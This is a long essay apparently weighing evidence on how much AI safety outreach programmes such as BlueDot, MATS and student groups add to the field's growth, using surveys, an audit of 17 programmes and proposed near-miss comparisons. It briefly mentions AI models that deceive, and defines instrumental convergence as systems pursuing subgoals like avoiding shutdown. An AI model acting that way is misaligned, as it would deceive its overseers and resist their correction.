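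The funder found some of the 2023 survey's respondents through organisations that do outreach, so people whom such organisations had helped were more likely to be in the sample. If they were twice as likely to be in it as everyone else, a true share of 43% would appear as 60% in the survey. The factor of two is a guess, but the sampling almost certainly inflated the share somewhat. Bergal acknowledges the problem, and her team tries to correct for it when it uses the data. She adds that people answering a funder's questions may have been thinking about the funder's projects.

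There is some evidence of that from 2020. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from a list of 34 influences, but 13th or 15th when they wrote down whatever they liked. Rose suspects that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it. He also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming one organisation, work or discussion platform among the most important influences of their lives and later ranking a different one above it. The 60% comes from unprompted written answers, so it is less affected by this, though respondents still knew who was asking.

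It is also hard to tell how much student groups mattered. Open Philanthropy notes that quite a few respondents in 2020 had founded or run the group they credited. A group can't have recruited its own founder, though running it may have made her more committed. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the credit that respondents gave to all 66 groups they mentioned, while those at Princeton and MIT got far less. Rose thinks this might mean that outreach could have done more at places like Princeton and MIT, although some of the groups were newer. To find out, you would have to count how many people from each university entered the field by any route. If Princeton produced as many as Stanford without much help from a group, Stanford's group mattered less than its members believe.

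Some biases in the surveys make outreach look less important than it was. In 2020, 36% of respondents had first met these ideas with the involvement of someone they knew personally. That person may have learned about them from a student group that the respondent never attended and so never listed. But the surveys also can't show how many people outreach drove away, since nobody who had left in disgust would have been on an adviser's list. The surveys may therefore overstate a programme's net effect even if every respondent described it accurately.

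### Can people tell what a programme did for them?

Even an honest respondent with a good memory may not know what would have happened otherwise. Economists have tested how well people judge this by asking participants in randomised experiments, where the true average effect is known.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared what people thought three American employment programmes had done for them with estimates from experiments. In two of the programmes, the people who reported larger benefits were not the ones the programme seemed to have helped more. In the third, reported and estimated benefits were modestly related, perhaps because the question was better worded. Participants seemed to rely on rough signs, such as how well they were doing afterwards. If people in AI safety do the same, those with good jobs will tend to credit whatever programme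 they attended, and both of the funder's surveys went mainly to people who were doing well.

*Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (McKenzie, 2016) studied business owners who had entered a competition whose winners received $50,000 on average. Winners overestimated how much the prize had raised their chance of running a business at all, and how much it had helped the business grow. A fellow who believes she would never have entered AI safety without her fellowship could be making the first mistake. Some of the judgements in the funder's surveys are easier, though. A student can be fairly sure she hadn't heard of a field before a friend told her about it, even if she can't be sure she wouldn't have heard of it the following year.

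Respondents may also misremember their younger selves. Those surveyed in 2020 had first encountered these ideas at a median age of 20, and on average thought 16 would have been best. Open Philanthropy warns that they may remember being more sympathetic to the ideas when they were younger than they actually were. That would make them look easier to recruit early. It could also make them feel they would have ended up in the field anyway, which would lead them to give outreach too little credit.

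*CEA's 2020 annual review* describes a survey of 145 members of local groups that had received larger grants in 2019 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that funds groups in the movement. The charity's staff judged that 86 of them had taken significant action, and rated the group's probable counterfactual effect as strong in 3 cases, moderate in 19 and weak in 64.

The review's grades seem to combine whether a group changed what somebody did with how valuable the change was. One example of a weak case is a person who works at an organisation close to the movement and doesn't think they would have considered the job without the group. The small number of strong cases therefore may not mean that groups seldom changed anyone's career. The groups also covered all of effective altruism, and some members will have gone into global health or animal welfare. Even so, a charity with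 every reason to think well of its groups could identify only three members whose lives it thought the groups had changed a great deal.

### What people said about their own careers

Bergal also asked people whose current work she admires how they got into it. She admits she chose the stories partly for effect, and some of the people in them work for the same funder, but the stories include details that a list of four influences leaves out.

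Adam Kaufman had thought since childhood that superintelligence would be frightening, but he assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the AI safety student team, where he made most of his close friends. At one of the team's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research organisation Redwood. Kaufman then went through MATS at Redwood and took time off from university to stay. He calls the student team "fairly counterfactual" and imagines that without it he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do".

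That is good evidence that the team mattered, but being confused doesn't mean he would have gone into banking. Kaufman also says that he grew more worried as language models improved, and after ChatGPT he would have seen that improvement with or without a reading group. The news could have convinced him that the problem was urgent, but it would not have given him the friends, or the conversation that he thinks got him his job.

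Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, discovered LessWrong and effective altruism at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. At Cambridge he spent time with the effective altruism group, but he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". In his second year he had a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours, which left him thinking he had been too much of a perfectionist about his career choice. He also got introductions to people working on AI safety, some of whom he already knew but had never brought himself to contact. After graduating he nearly took a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, but decided to try a year of safety internships instead.

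Nanda had known about the field for years and still almost didn't enter it. News coverage might have made it seem less weird to him, but he already knew it existed. If many people were like him, outreach recruited people partly by turning a vague interest into a decision, and news coverage does that poorly.

Others had already made the decision, and outreach changed what they did next. Somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. He was already doing safety research on a grant when he joined MATS in early 2023. There he planned Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and found some of its first staff. He says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance, guesses that having friends at Oxford who thought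 about AI safety led her to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner, which then led to a fellowship. Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have found his way into the field anyway.

In the earlier algebra's terms, Kaufman and Nanda are plausible examples of recruitment, and Hobbhahn, Brewer and Hazell mainly of steering. All five could truthfully have listed a programme among their top four influences, so a survey that counts such lists would score them the same.

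### BlueDot's class of 2022

The most useful numbers from this period come from one course, because the provider recorded its students' career plans beforehand. BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its 2022 course on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and made 342 offers. According to the applicants' CVs and career plans, 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, after surveying former students and searching their online profiles, BlueDot counted 123 who did so more or less full-time.

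That is 105 more people than at the start, but BlueDot doesn't claim to have recruited them all. Eighty-five had already said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 either intended to do something else or had no career plans. At one point BlueDot says most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, but in its conclusion it credits the course with all 20.

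If all 20 are right, the course recruited 19% of the 105 people known to have entered the field. The 20 are 16% of the full 123, somewhat more than the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed when estimating BlueDot's effect. The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 for 342 people, which is about £7,500 for each of the 20 and £1,400 for each of the 105.

The cost of an extra entrant depends largely on how many of the 85 people who planned to enter the field would have done so without the course. Some might have given up. The table shows the results under different assumptions about that number. The last column uses the 324 people who were not yet in the field.

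| Who would not have entered without the course | Extra entrants | Cost of each | Rise in entry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of the 20 | 15 | £10,000 | 5 points |
| All 20 | 20 | £7,500 | 6 points |
| All 20 and a quarter of the 85 | 41 | £3,700 | 13 points |
| All 105 | 105 | £1,400 | 32 points |

Even £10,000 is cheap for somebody who then does useful work for several years. But the second row also implies a very high baseline entry rate. If all 85 would have entered the field without the course, the rate for these students is about 26%, compared with 1% in the invented example earlier. People who apply for an alignment course are already unusual, and something, quite possibly other outreach, interested them in the subject before BlueDot did. For the 85, BlueDot claims only that the course helped them find good jobs sooner and do them better, and it doesn't estimate how much sooner.

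The count also has weaknesses. BlueDot admits that in 2022 it didn't know who was doing the reading or attending each session, so a few of the 123 may have taken very little of the course. Its own staff decided who counted as working on AI safety and whose plans had changed. It also had no comparison group. The 108 applicants who were not offered a place, or at least those who only just missed out, could have served as a rough one, but the analysis doesn't cover what they did later.

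The biggest problem with using BlueDot's comparison as a baseline from before the publicity is its dates. BlueDot compared people's plans from January 2022 with what they were doing two years later. ChatGPT, the open letters and the Bletchley Park summit all came in between. A software engineer who took the course out of curiosity in 2022 and changed jobs in the summer of 2023 may have been responding to GPT-4 as much as to the course readings. If publicity alone would have brought in 5 of the 20, the first row of the table applies.

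Or she may have needed both, like Tom in the earlier example, and then the course should get full counterfactual credit for her. BlueDot could narrow this down by asking each of the 20 when they first applied for an AI safety job. Anyone who applied before December 2022 was not reacting to ChatGPT.

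## Do people now find the field without outreach?

BlueDot's 2022 students applied for their course before ChatGPT existed, while people who have applied since 2023 did so when AI risk was already in the news. If publicity has raised the rate at which people enter the field without outreach, the increase should appear among those who entered after 2022. Some of them probably came without a reading group, a course or an adviser, but nobody seems to know how many.

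Programmes could settle much of this question by asking applicants how and when they first heard of AI safety. A programme that had asked every year since 2021 could see whether fewer applicants now mention a student group and more mention the news. The MATS fellowship collects something close to this. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes the summer 2026 application form, on which applicants listed the AI safety courses, programmes and organisations they had already been involved with, and for how long. MATS tested whether the answers predicted which applicants its mentors would want, and found that they barely did. It did not use them to trace how applicants had found the field. A fault in the form also swapped the follow-up questions about courses and research programmes, so it is unclear which course many applicants had taken.

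### Applications to MATS

Application numbers are a cruder guide. The table shows completed applications for five rounds, from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Round | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

The summer rounds grew by 23% and then by 52%, and the winter rounds by 48%. This growth is fast, but all five rounds came after the publicity of 2023, so we can't compare them with earlier ones. The timing also isn't clear evidence that news coverage caused the growth. The largest round closed before the hacking incidents of July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation that September, so the biggest surge in attention, which followed those events, can't have caused it.

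The totals also overstate how many new people are applying. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Even so, the 1,633 first-time applicants that summer outnumbered all the applicants for summer 2024 by 38%, so the number of new people must have grown. Mentors put 15.2% of returning applicants on their ranked lists but only 6.2% of first-timers, and 86 of the 188 people they ranked had applied before.

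The share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26, which is weak evidence that the subject has become more respectable in universities. It then fell to 8% in the last round, but the shares for that round add up to only 75%, so missing answers may explain much of the drop.

None of this shows that applicants found the field without outreach. A student who took a BlueDot course and joined a campus group before applying to MATS counts the same in the table as one who read about Geoffrey Hinton in a newspaper and then looked up fellowships. MATS has also aimed some of its advertising at AI safety student groups. The number of applicants would grow whether publicity were replacing outreach or outreach were working better than ever.

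### Publicity, outreach and commerce

Counts of the whole field have the same weakness. 80,000 Hours estimates that the field grew by about 3,000% between 2017 and 2025, or a little over 50% a year. Its figure for 2025 was just over a thousand people, which would have grown to only about 1,500 by 2026 at that rate. In October 2026, however, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact said that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full time on making AI go well. Both numbers are rough, and "making AI go well" is a looser description than reducing catastrophic risk, so the gap could easily come from whom each of them counted rather than from faster growth.

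Even if the field's growth did accelerate, publicity need not be the cause, because outreach has grown too. MATS alone has trained 446 fellows in four years. Kairos and Constellation estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, as many people as Erwan's lower figure for the entire field. With that many trainees, the field would probably have grown after 2023 even without media coverage.

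David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, thinks most AI researchers became interested in alignment because it turned out to be useful, not because they were curious or feared extinction. In 2020, language models such as GPT-3 could do many things, but getting them to do those things took special skill. Methods for making a model do what its user wanted suddenly had commercial value, and interest in alignment surged. For a time, Krueger kept meeting students who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors told them it was a waste of time. Within a few years, the professors agreed that alignment was a core technical problem, though most still denied that it had anything to do with extinction.

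Krueger noticed a further change in 2021 and especially in 2022, when researchers who had been in AI as long as he had began coming to him frightened about extinction and asking what to do. If he remembers this correctly, serious concern was spreading among AI researchers before the open letters and mostly before ChatGPT, and publicity would explain only part of the growth in the number of safety researchers between 2021 and 2024. This is one person's recollection, and worried colleagues had more reason than others to seek him out. But it is consistent with the experience of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who changed their minds by watching the technology.

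Commercial work also makes it harder to count the people who find the field without outreach. A researcher who trains a chatbot to follow instructions works on alignment in the sense her employer cares about, but may never think about catastrophe. Krueger himself worried that the methods popular at the time did little to make AI trustworthy. If the field includes researchers like her, many people have found it without outreach, but if it includes only people trying to prevent a catastrophe, the number is smaller and much harder to determine.

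A headcount combines people brought in by publicity, outreach and commerce, but each cause should produce a different pattern of entry. People brought in by publicity should arrive soon after big news events, many of them from universities with no student group or from jobs unrelated to AI. If outreach is responsible, universities with active groups should produce more entrants than similar universities without them. Commerce should mostly have drawn in machine learning researchers, from about 2020, to work on problems that companies will pay to solve.

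### How many of BlueDot's entrants needed BlueDot?

The earlier estimate for BlueDot is the closest thing to a current figure for what outreach adds. Nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's 7,000 students now work in the field, and the estimate assumes that 10% of them, or nearly 100 people, are there because of the course. That assumption is important because BlueDot has taught between a third and a half of the field, if Erwan's count of the field is right. It means that each of the nearly 1,000 would have had a 90% chance of entering the field without the course. This is a much smaller effect than raising every student's chance of entering by ten percentage points, which would have added 700 people.

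The table shows the results if the effect was smaller or larger. The 3% is an invented low figure. The 19% is the share of entrants from the 2022 course whose entry into the field BlueDot credits to the course.

| Effect on those who entered | Careers added | Careers added per current staff member | Would have entered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 4 | 970 |
| 10% | 100 | 14 | 900 |
| 19% | 190 | 27 | 810 |

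The top of the range is probably a little too high, because the 19% leaves out people who already worked in the field when they started the course. With them included, the figures in BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* imply about 160 careers. The 2022 students were also unusual, since more than a third of them ended up in the field, compared with 14% of BlueDot's students overall. Later students have had less time to find jobs, and many may have been less committed to begin with.

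80,000 Hours concludes that BlueDot's seven staff have each probably contributed more than they would have in a job without this multiplier. That conclusion survives almost any plausible number. If an extra entrant does about as much good as a member of staff would have done in direct work, BlueDot breaks even at seven careers, an effect of 0.7%. (80,000 Hours notes that a full count would also have to allow for the work of people outside the staff, such as course facilitators, for graduates who will leave the field and for others who will enter it later.)

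But the estimate can't show whether publicity has made the courses less valuable. Suppose the effect was 19% for students in 2022 and is 3% for students now. BlueDot would have lost about five sixths of its recruitment effect per entrant, but the count of nearly 1,000 would be the same and the courses would still be well worth running.

### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist checked how 17 AI safety programmes measure their results. The programmes included MATS, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, the Pathfinder Fellowship, Horizon's policy fellowship and the fellowship at Anthropic. The specialist, who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of them, used AI to find the programmes' claims and then compared every figure with the live page. Funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes.

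| What the programme has published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures that it chose before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentions a counterfactual estimates it by asking participants. The strongest claims tend to appear in the least careful documents. LASR Labs, a research programme, tells potential applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and the Talos Fellowship reports 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Neither has published an impact report. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role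 or say how many graduates it asked. Its analysis of the 2022 course is much more open. Several organisations give different figures for the same thing on different pages, which the auditor attributes to updates rather than dishonesty.

The auditor found that the organisations with the most money shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* concludes that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. BlueDot's own claim for 2022 works out at a similar rate, about 6% of the students it admitted, but neither estimate used a comparison group. Arb also warns that the camp attracts people who are already interested,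 so participants who seem to have become researchers because of the camp might have done so anyway.

A MATS staff member offered a less flattering explanation for the camp's openness, saying that the camp was short of money and needed to persuade donors. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. Some funders may therefore know more than the audit shows, since it covers what outsiders can check. That doesn't much help anyone else work out whether these programmes bring new people into the field or mostly take in people who would have joined anyway.

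In January 2024 Chris Clay, who had gathered more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, publicly asked for someone to find out what proportion of alumni would have entered AI safety without their fellowship. As far as the auditor could tell, nobody has done this.

### What MATS alumni report

In 2024 MATS, one of the more open programmes in the audit, surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Sixty-eight per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong.

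The survey's main counterfactual figure is that 78 per cent of respondents said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The auditor objects that this combines two very different answers. The figure also doesn't show how many of these respondents would have entered the field without the programme. A few respondents thought the programme had harmed them. One said it had made them feel they had no place in the field and had slowed their involvement, but added that this was not only MATS's fault.

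In summer 2023 MATS paid fellows $4,800 a month, and 30% of the alumni who responded would have taken part for nothing. The auditor found the 30% figure most telling, and argues that people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research anyway. If so, the good results of MATS alumni may reflect how well MATS picks people rather than how much it changes them.

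That is possible, but the 30% is weaker evidence than it looks. About 22 people said they would have done MATS without pay, but that doesn't mean they would have found a way into the field without MATS. Someone might offer to work for free because she sees no other route. The other 70% wanted at least some money.

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a later MATS survey, most of them from more recent rounds. When they explained how MATS had helped, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. These mostly help people advance in a field they have already found, so they count towards the steering effect. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and advises treating the results as an upper bound.

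The two surveys don't work as a before-and-after comparison, because the first included people who joined in the summer of 2023 and the second went to alumni of every period. MATS's reports on them also give no figure for how many would have entered the field without MATS.

### The near-miss comparison

Each of the 17 programmes turns away most of its applicants, gives them scores and keeps their contact details. The auditor suggests using the people who only just missed out to estimate what would have happened to the people who only just got in. The steps are simple:

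1. Decide what counts as success before looking at the data. The auditor proposes working full time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Take the scores from past rounds and find the cutoff for admission.
3. Pick out the applicants a little above the cutoff and those a little below it.
4. Look up what they all did next. Jobs and papers are mostly public, on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so nobody needs to answer a survey.
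5. Compare the two groups. With enough applicants, you can plot success against score on each side of the cutoff and measure the jump where the lines meet it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Applicants gave their details to apply for a place, not to take part in a study. The auditor therefore thinks a programme should either ask for new consent or document a legal justification, and should also remove names before the analysis and report nothing about individuals.

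The method relies on the scores being too imprecise to separate people near the cutoff, and they do seem to be. When one senior researcher looked back at his ratings of 60 junior colleagues, the average had hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. He had originally rated one of the two who did best below average. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive rounds. Applicants a point below the cutoff were therefore quite possibly as good as those a point above it.

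Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 people just above the cutoff work in the field eighteen months later, and 45 of 100 people just below it do. In that case, the programme raised the chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points. If the programme counted only its own alumni, it would report a success rate of 60%, although three quarters of those 60 people would have entered without it.

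The 45% is the most important number for judging the effect of publicity, because it estimates how often people like these enter the field without the programme. If 25% of near-misses from 2022 had entered, and 45% of those from 2025, something would have made it easier to get in without the programme.

Publicity may not be the explanation, though. Someone MATS rejects can join another fellowship or apply again, as a quarter of its latest applicants did. The comparison therefore measures what one programme adds when the others already exist, not what outreach as a whole adds. Near-misses had also found the field before they applied, so we can learn something about fellowships by comparing them, but very little about the effect of a first campus talk or video.

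MATS also presents a practical difficulty because it has no single cutoff. About 600 of the summer 2026 applicants advanced on their scores, and mentors then ranked those who had applied to work with them. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. The people on the waiting list would be the natural comparison group.

### Objections to the design

With 100 people on each side, as in the invented example, chance alone could produce a difference of about 15 percentage points, and the true effect in that example could plausibly lie anywhere between 1 and 29 points. Most programmes are smaller. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and ARENA, which teaches technical skills, takes about 30.

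The auditor suggests pooling data from several programmes. Ten times as many people would narrow the range to about 11 to 19 points, but nobody would learn which programmes worked. One commenter on the audit feared that readers would take an inconclusive study as proof that programmes don't work. Another correctly replied that failing to detect an effect is different from showing there isn't one, and that funders can make reasonable decisions with imperfect estimates.

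A harder problem is that comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff leaves out the few best participants, through whom programmes may do most of their good. Someone who has selected participants for ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps in AI safety, agreed that the fifteenth-best applicant is much like the sixteenth. But he thinks of the bootcamp as mainly for the best three, who may well go on to achieve more than the other twelve combined.

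The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to get into the field without help, so a programme may change their careers less than those of people near the cutoff. That is probably right for recruitment but much less convincing for steering. If one fellow in a hundred founds an important organisation, as Marius Hobbhahn did with Apollo Research, a near-miss study could find no effect even though the programme was well worth its cost. As the auditor says, a funder can use such a study to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

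MATS's staff member argued that recruitment was the wrong test, because MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. It picks the strongest applicants, many of whom might have entered the field eventually. In its 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. In making this defence, the staff member conceded that much of MATS's value was never in recruiting people. That isn't a problem for the design, though. The auditor pointed out that the date of somebody's first job is public, so a study could compare how long people on either side of the cutoff took to get one.

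The sharpest disagreement was over whether MATS should run an experiment to get stronger evidence. A commenter with experience of global health suggested that for one round, MATS choose at random among its best applicants and follow everyone for several years. MATS's staff member answered that there may be only a few years left before AI matches people at most things, so a single round of slightly worse fellows could do real damage. He added that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that good mentors are scarcer than good fellows. The most important results take six to eighteen months to appear, and he doubted that they would change much.

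Those are decent reasons not to randomise, at least for places with the most sought-after mentors, but they hardly apply to studying the records of past rounds. As the auditor replied, such a study would not require any mentor to accept an unwanted fellow or make any cohort worse. It wouldn't involve much waiting either, since people who applied in 2023 and 2024 have already had their eighteen months. A programme that did want to randomise could hold a lottery only among applicants it can't tell apart, and announce it in advance. Another commenter suggested giving the losers a certificate saying that they had been good enough to get in.

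ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. According to ML4Good, the assessment includes the survey's response rate, an attempt to estimate what happened to people who didn't reply, a full cost per outcome, and the main caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps. It still has no comparison group but plans to create one for its next cohort.

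It is well placed to do so. A typical bootcamp receives 130 to 150 applications, interviews about 40 people and accepts around 20. A dozen bootcamps a year would therefore provide about 240 participants and a similar number of applicants rejected after an interview. A year of records would be enough to detect a difference of 15 points, at a tiny fraction of the €30,000 that one bootcamp costs.

### Comparing entrants from before and after 2023

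None of these surveys, audits and assessments compares people who entered the field before the publicity with those who entered after it, and such a study may not exist. Without one, we cannot tell whether newcomers now find the field by themselves or still need as much help as ever, though both are plausible.

A good study would start from a list of people who work in the field, taken from employers' staff pages and the author lists of papers, because a list of programme alumni would leave out people who entered unaided. It would ask everyone the same questions: when they first heard of AI risk and from whom, when they first learned that they could work on it, and when they first applied for a job or a course. People can remember dates more easily than they can judge what they would have done otherwise, and they can check dates against old emails. If 20% of those who entered in 2021 had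 no contact with a group, course or adviser beforehand, compared with 50% of those who entered in 2025, that would be strong evidence that more people were finding their own way.

The study would also need data on applicants who narrowly missed a place on the same programmes in both periods, and would have to adjust their rates of entry into the field for two other changes. When applications double and places don't, the applicants who narrowly miss out are stronger than before and would enter the field more often for that reason alone. More jobs in the field would also help rejected applicants, regardless of publicity. To separate the effect of publicity from that of commercial demand, the study could compare machine learning researchers, for whom alignment became useful at work, with lawyers, economists and others for whom it mostly didn't.

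An easier test is now possible because attention to AI risk jumped within a few days in September 2026, too quickly for student groups or companies' research needs to have changed much. Any programme that was accepting applications at the time could count how many people applied in the weeks before and after the jump, and how many of the later applicants had never taken a course or been to a meeting. It would have to wait another year or two to see whether they stayed in the field.

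## Who still does not find the field unaided?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, millions of people could read that somebody inside an AI company feared extinction. To end up in AI safety, one of those readers has to take four steps. She has to hear of the risk, understand the argument well enough to judge it, and learn that people work on the problem and that someone like her could join them. Then she has to act, perhaps by applying for a course or a job, or by writing to her representative. News coverage clearly produces the first step, but outreach could still add most for people who get stuck at one of the other three.

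### Where people stop

In a September 2026 poll, nearly three quarters of Americans said they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. But when people worry about AI, they usually have something else in mind, such as jobs or criminals who use AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reports that when pollsters ask specifically about AI risks, people rank catastrophe somewhat below nearer-term harms. When pollsters ask which issues matter most in general, hardly anyone mentions AI.

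No pollster seems to have asked whether people know that jobs in AI safety exist, so we lack polling data on the third step. But a person can stop there for years. Max Nadeau, for example, learned only at college that anyone worked on the problem. At the fourth step, most American voters who expect extinction from AI don't rank it among their top issues.

These polls asked different people different questions, so you can't combine them to find out how many people drop out at each step. Studies of particular groups are more informative.

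### What AI researchers know

AI researchers ought to need outreach less than most people. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, the largest conference on the subject. Only 111 replied. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field also belonged to.

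Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

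| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

(Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

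The survey probably makes researchers look more ignorant than they are, because it tested names. Half the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, which is a large part of what instrumental convergence means. And 43% were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for something most of them do every day when they train a model. On the other hand, people who care about AI safety were more likely to answer, so the typical researcher may know less than the typical respondent. The CeSIA essay mentions that a third of researchers at NeurIPS did not know what the letters AGI stand for. (They stand for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.)

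Respondents' beliefs were also less firm than they look. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but together they amount to lukewarm concern.

Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but it is equally plausible that worried people seek it out. The survey included a small experiment on whether reading changes views, in which respondents read one of four short passages chosen at random: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news story about AI. Views hardly changed after any of them. But only 87 people got that far, about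 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

### One conversation in 2022

Talking to researchers seems to have influenced them more than giving them something to read, at least before the publicity. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented some arguments for worrying about advanced AI and asked what they thought. Five or six months later Gates contacted 86 of them again, and 82 replied. Fifty-one per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work.

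ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so it can't explain those answers. Politeness might explain some of them, since the researchers were replying to their interviewer, and there was no comparison group. Oddly, none of the people who did something new had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. When Gates raised the idea, researchers seemed to treat it as a practical question of whether any alignment work was close to what they already did and whether they were free to take it up. Many had reached the third step and wanted someone to show them a project.

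The same conversation would probably change fewer beliefs now. Gates saw faint signs that the interviews had more lasting effects on people who were new to the subject, and few AI researchers can still be new to it. The CeSIA essay is pessimistic about single conversations in general. It cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on ten-minute doorstep conversations between canvassers and voters, which shift attitudes by a tiny amount, about 0.08 standard deviations. But canvassers mostly meet people who already have an opinion, whereas some of the researchers interviewed in 2022 had never had to form one. As publicity leads more people to form an opinion about AI risk, talking to them will become more like canvassing.

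Two changes since 2022 might offset this. There must be fewer people today who think human-level AI will never arrive, and in 2022 people with that view almost never reported changing their minds. There are also many more projects and jobs to point people to. A repeat of the study might well find fewer changed beliefs but more new actions.

### Experienced professionals

Senior researchers in Gates's sample were more likely than junior ones to have heard of AI safety already, so ignorance of the subject isn't holding them back. David Krueger's frightened colleagues had also accepted the argument already and needed someone to ask. A 45-year-old researcher can't learn from a newspaper which of the methods in her own publications would be useful.

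Experienced people may also rule themselves out. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes technical researchers who told her their training made them ill-suited to talking to politicians. She disagrees, because some of her colleagues with scientific backgrounds do it very well. There is much less evidence that experienced lawyers, managers or civil servants rule themselves out, and whether the field has room for them is a separate question.

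### Lawmakers and officials

Much of what is known about people outside computing comes from politicians. Few of them will take a job in AI safety, so outreach to them aims to help them understand the risk and act on it in office.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), began briefing British lawmakers in late 2024, a year after their government hosted the Bletchley Park summit. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) judged that 80–85% of those she met were still only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT occasionally. One staffer told her it was "only good for chicken recipes". Members of Parliament typically have three to five staff, who spend most of their time on constituents' problems, so nobody in the office has time to study AI. One parliamentarian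 assured her that if a system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it.

Political party made little difference to how the meetings went. A background in computer science mattered more, as did experience with other problems that require many countries to cooperate, such as environmental ones.

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) draws on the ControlAI campaign, which Alfour designed, and claims that persuasion is the easiest of four steps (attention, information, persuasion and action) because lawmakers already care about staying alive. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 had backed a statement that cites expert warnings about extinction and calls for binding regulation.

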